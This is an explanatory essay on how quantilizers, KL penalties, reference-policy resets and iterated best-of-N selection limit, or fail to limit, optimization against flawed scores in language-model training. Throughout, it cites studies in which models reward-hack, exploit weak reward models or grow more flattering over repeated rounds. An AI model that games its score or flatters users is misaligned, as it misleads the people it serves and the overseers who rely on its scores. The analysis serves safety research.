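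Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the simple 1/q guarantee holds if the score omits only harms, but can fail if it also omits large benefits. Suppose half of the base actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, so the base distribution looks safe. But if the harmful actions are the top half by score, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose only harmful actions. When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

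Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a simulated one-legged robot for leaning forward, although the real aim was for it to hop forward. An ordinary learning algorithm made the robot lean until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than the ordinary algorithms in all three tasks, but plain imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two.

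*Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that because lowering q seems to improve performance, developers are tempted to keep lowering it until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to make the systems it builds, or later versions of itself, quantilize too.

### Reference policies and early stopping

In language model training, the usual counterpart of the base distribution is the reference policy. Training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If training runs to completion, it multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose 2% of the reference policy's answers flatter the user, and that these score 1 while all others score 0. With β = 1, the share of flattering answers rises to 5.3%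 and stays there however long training lasts. With β = 0.25, it rises to 53%.

This penalty limits total optimization, but the limit can be very loose. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can be at most 1/β nats from the reference policy, because beyond that distance the penalty would exceed any possible gain in score. The limit is 10 nats for β = 0.1 and 1,000 nats for β = 0.001.

A limit on KL divergence also gives weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantilizer does, because it restricts the average change in probability rather than the change for each answer. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 is 1 nat from its base distribution and makes any answer at most 2.7 times as likely. Another policy at the same distance could raise an answer's probability from one in a million to about 9.5%.

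In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) show how much early stopping can matter when the score is flawed. They rewarded a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for giving answers that its original version considered likely. After 500 updates, the model solved 19.6% of a set of mathematics problems, while an early-stopped version solved 63.5%. Each additional word lowers the total probability of an answer, so this reward favoured answers that were too short. When Mittal and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the final and early-stopped versions both solved about 67%.

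Early stopping worked because the researchers could check the answers. If a developer's only measure of helpfulness is the flawed score, that score may keep rising while the answers get worse, and the developer won't know when to stop.

### Thirty rounds of keeping the better half

Suppose a developer uses a mild quantilizer, with q = 1/2, which at most doubles the chance of any action. The developer then trains a model to copy the quantilizer's choices and uses that model as the base distribution for the next round. The new base is the top half of the original distribution, so its top half is the original's top quarter. After 30 rounds, the model chooses only from the top 1/2^30, or about a billionth, of the original distribution.

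The table follows a harmful action that starts with a probability of one in a million and that the score ranks above everything else.

| Round | Share of the original distribution still in use | Chance of the harmful action | Chance if the base never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.0002% |
| 19 | 1 in 524,288 | 52% | 0.0002% |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | 100% | 0.0002% |

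No single round more than doubled the risk. If the developer had started each round from the original distribution, the thirtieth round would have been no more dangerous than the first.

The same thing happens with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a scoring procedure picks the best. Let F be the fraction of the model's answers that score at or below some level. The best of 16 answers scores at or below that level only if all 16 do, which has probability F^16. If a new model learns to produce these winners directly, the best of 16 of its answers scores at or below the level with probability (F^16)^16, or F^256. After ten rounds, the exponent is 16^10, or about 1.1 × 10^12. The final model's answers are therefore as good as the best of about a trillion answers from the original model, although each selection compared only 16.

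These calculations rely on three assumptions:

- **Each model copies the selected answers perfectly.** Real training introduces errors, and if they undo as much as a round of selection gains, progress stops, as it does at the error threshold in evolution.
- **The score stays the same.** If the developer used 30 unrelated scores in turn, the final answers would be in the top half on each one but extreme on none. The guarantee against hidden harm would still weaken by a factor of two each round.
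- **Enough variation remains.** A fixed stock of 1,000 answers is down to one after about ten halvings. To go further, each new model has to write good answers that weren't in the stock.

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) tested how far real training follows this pattern by training a model that summarises news articles to imitate its own best-of-N answers. When the base stayed fixed, the score levelled off, sooner for best-of-4 than for best-of-16. When they replaced the base with the current model every 1,000 updates, the score kept rising, even though each round used only best-of-2 or best-of-4. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) likewise notes that one round of such training makes a model only as good as best-of-N and that improving it further takes more rounds.

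Small steps with a moving base made training more stable and reduced the compute it needed, but the model still had to move about as far from the original to reach a given score as it did with a fixed base. Google DeepMind used a version of this method, with best-of-2 and a slowly moving base, to train its Gemma 1.1 models. Mild selection suits long training runs for much the same reason that a breeder who saves half of the plants each generation can eventually get further than one who saves a tenth.

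Even with a fixed base distribution, the total optimization can become strong if a system takes many actions in a row. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a plan has 30 steps and the system samples each one from the top half of a fixed distribution. Each action becomes at most twice as likely, but a particular sequence of 30 actions can become about a billion times as likely. If the system instead samples a whole plan at once from the top half of all plans, no plan becomes more than twice as likely.

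### Distance per step and distance in total

KL divergence shows the same difference between a step and a total. Consider a policy that produces numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Moving the centre of the curve by a distance d gives a KL divergence of

D = d²/2 nats.

A step of 0.001 nats therefore moves the centre by about 0.045. After 1,000 such steps in the same direction, the centre has moved by 44.7, and the KL divergence from the original policy is 44.7²/2, or about 1,000 nats. If the steps go in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the centre typically ends up about 1.4 from where it started, which is a KL divergence of about 1 nat.

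A limit of 0.001 nats per step permits both outcomes. Training usually falls between them, because each update is partly noise and partly a response to what the score consistently rewards. If only a tenth of each step's length points in a consistent direction and the rest is random, the total after 1,000 steps is about 11 nats, nearly all of it from the consistent part.

Adding up the divergences of separate steps can therefore greatly understate the total. In the best-of-16 example, each round's model is 1.8 nats from the previous round's. These steps add up to 18 nats over ten rounds, but the final model is 26.7 nats from the original.

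Many training algorithms limit each step by "clipping", which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor in one round. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report by the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a training run in which this factor was 1.4 for increases. If a token's probability started at one in a million and grew by that factor each round, it would reach 50% after about 39 rounds.

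Limiting the size of each training step helps keep training stable and gives developers more opportunities to notice a problem. But only a limit on the model's total distance from a fixed starting point restricts how strongly training can optimize the score in the end.

### How developers let the reference move

A fixed reference policy can hinder long training runs. In NVIDIA's run, researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic and following instructions, all with answers that programs could check. As the model moved away from its reference policy, the KL penalty came to dominate training and the updates had less and less effect. The researchers then replaced the reference policy with a recent version of the model and continued training.

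The researchers trained the model in eight successive stages, which took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on the 32 chips they used. Average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the improvement on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required format. The researchers also changed the data, the rewards and the permitted answer length between stages, so the gains can't be attributed to the resets alone. But when they extended the first stage without a reset, the model's score on one set of coding problems fell sharply.

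The researchers usually reset the reference when scores on their validation problems fell or stopped improving. A cautious developer would stop training at that point. Continuing may be reasonable when a program can check the answers, since a higher score then usually means that the model solves more problems. But when the score only predicts human approval, resetting the reference in this way would remove the main limit on how far the model can drift.

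Other developers replace the reference policy on a fixed schedule. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run with a 32-billion-parameter model in which the latest version of the model became the new reference every 400 updates.

With such resets, each round that runs to completion multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score/β), so m rounds multiply it by e^(m × score/β). A single round with a penalty of β/m would give the same result. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses this equivalence to compare repeated rounds with a single optimization from a fixed reference.

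In the earlier example (β = 1), one round raised the share of flattering answers from 2% to 5.3%. With a reset after every round, the share reaches 75% after five rounds and 99.8% after ten. The odds of a flattering answer grow by the same factor each round, just as the odds of a favoured gene variant do each generation. Although the developer never changes β, the penalty is effectively only a tenth as strong by the tenth round.

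Some researchers drop the KL penalty altogether. Mittal and colleagues trained three models with only a reward for correct mathematical answers, using 500 updates for the two smaller models and 1,000 for the largest. Training was stable and performance did not collapse. This is evidence that the penalty isn't always necessary when a program can check the answers, at least over this many updates.

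Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, instead use a constraint that adapts to each answer. They ask the original model to correct the answer with as few changes as possible, then train the new model towards the corrected version if that version scores higher. The original model usually leaves a good answer unchanged, so the constraint barely affects it. In their comparison, a fixed KL penalty made both the score and the distance from the original model level off. With no constraint, the model eventually produced nonsense and its score collapsed. With the adaptive constraint, both the score and the distance kept rising.

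On four sets of programming problems, the adaptive method improved average performance by 30.8% compared with DAPO, a recent training method. The constraint stops the model from writing broken answers, but it doesn't limit how far the model's behaviour can move. For example, it might leave a fluent, flattering answer uncorrected.

### Repeated training against a flawed score

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton established the standard way to study what happens when training optimizes a proxy too strongly. They trained models to score well on a small reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, and used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. As training continued, the small model's score kept rising, but the larger model's "gold" score rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty, which penalizes a model for moving away from its starting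 behavior, did not measurably improve the gold score.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports much the same result with newer models. The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight model to score well with a 14-billion-weight judge, which rated answers without first reasoning about them. They tried KL penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and no penalty. In every case, a much larger judge found similar signs of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the score. Even a fixed reference policy is therefore not enough if the model can reach the exploits within the permitted distance.

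Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the effect of repeating the whole process. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences about the latest model's answers, trained a new reward model on them and then trained the language model for 6,000 updates. A reward model with 7 billion weights supplied the preferences in place of human raters. In most experiments, the reward models used in training had only 70 million weights, so they had plenty of flaws for the language model to exploit.

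After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the model was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. Later rounds worked best when Wolf and colleagues restarted the language model from its original version each time and trained the reward model on all the preferences collected so far. The gold score then stayed positive even at large distances, and the gap between the two scores narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

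Starting each round from the latest model instead gave much worse results. The model began each new round far from the original, exploited the reward model again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new data. Starting from a blend of earlier versions worked better, and results improved steadily, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

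In this experiment, only the knowledge in the reward model accumulated when the language model restarted each round. When it didn't restart, the exploits accumulated too. Each restart discards what the language model had learned, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that this limits possible gains.

But moving the reference can also help. In one experiment, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference with keeping the original and reducing the penalty to β/i in round i. In theory, both lead to the same best policy, but the resets produced a higher gold score. The researchers think this is because each new reference keeps the model close to a region where the reward model was still reliable, whereas a weaker penalty towards the original lets it leave that region.

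The two results probably differ because the earlier rounds passed on different behaviour. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also reports a separate test, with a 1-billion-weight model and 1,500 updates in total, in which longer intervals between resets gave a better balance between gold score and distance. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 updates per round with a very small penalty, and their model was already exploiting the score by the end of the first round. A reset can preserve good or bad behaviour, so the developer has to know which the model has before making it the new starting point.

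### Models that stay close to where they started

The repeated-selection examples assume that the model keeps changing, but reinforcement learning often changes a model less than they suggest. Each episode supplies at most about one bit of information, and many training runs are short. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, studied a form of training that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small set of corrections. The rank of these corrections determines how many independent patterns of change they can contain. In models with 1 to 3 billion weights, training without a KL penalty, which discourages a model's outputs from drifting from the original's, preserved accuracy on reasoning tasks, and models with lower-rank corrections stayed closer to the original.

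Rottman and colleagues describe their results as exploratory and call for longer runs. They also derived an upper limit on the KL divergence for a simplified network, and this limit grows with both the rank and the number of updates. A low rank may therefore slow drift without preventing it. Rank is also a poor guide to how much behaviour will change, since Morris and colleagues achieved so much by training just 13 numbers.

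Training may also change a model only to a limited extent because it tends to reinforce what the model already does. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then produces an answer. In this model, training without a KL penalty concentrates on whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start. This is reassuring if an honest strategy and an exploit earn equal scores, since the honest one will usually be more common to begin with. Mittal and colleagues tested the broader idea that reinforcement learning only makes a model more confident in answers it already prefers, but found that rewarding correct answers improved performance more than this could explain, especially on hard problems.

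This is less reassuring if the exploit scores higher than an honest answer. Suppose the exploit starts as one in a million answers and scores 0.1 more. With β = 0.1 and a reset after each completed round, its odds grow by a factor of e per round, so it becomes as common as the honest answer after about 14 rounds.

That calculation assumes that the model tries the exploit often enough to learn from it. With 512 attempts per update, as in the DeepSeek run, an answer with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in 2,000 updates, so it might never appear during training. Limited sampling can therefore protect against very rare exploits, much as a particular mutation may take a long time to appear in a small population. But flattery that starts at 2% of answers would appear about ten times in every update, so limited sampling would not protect against it.
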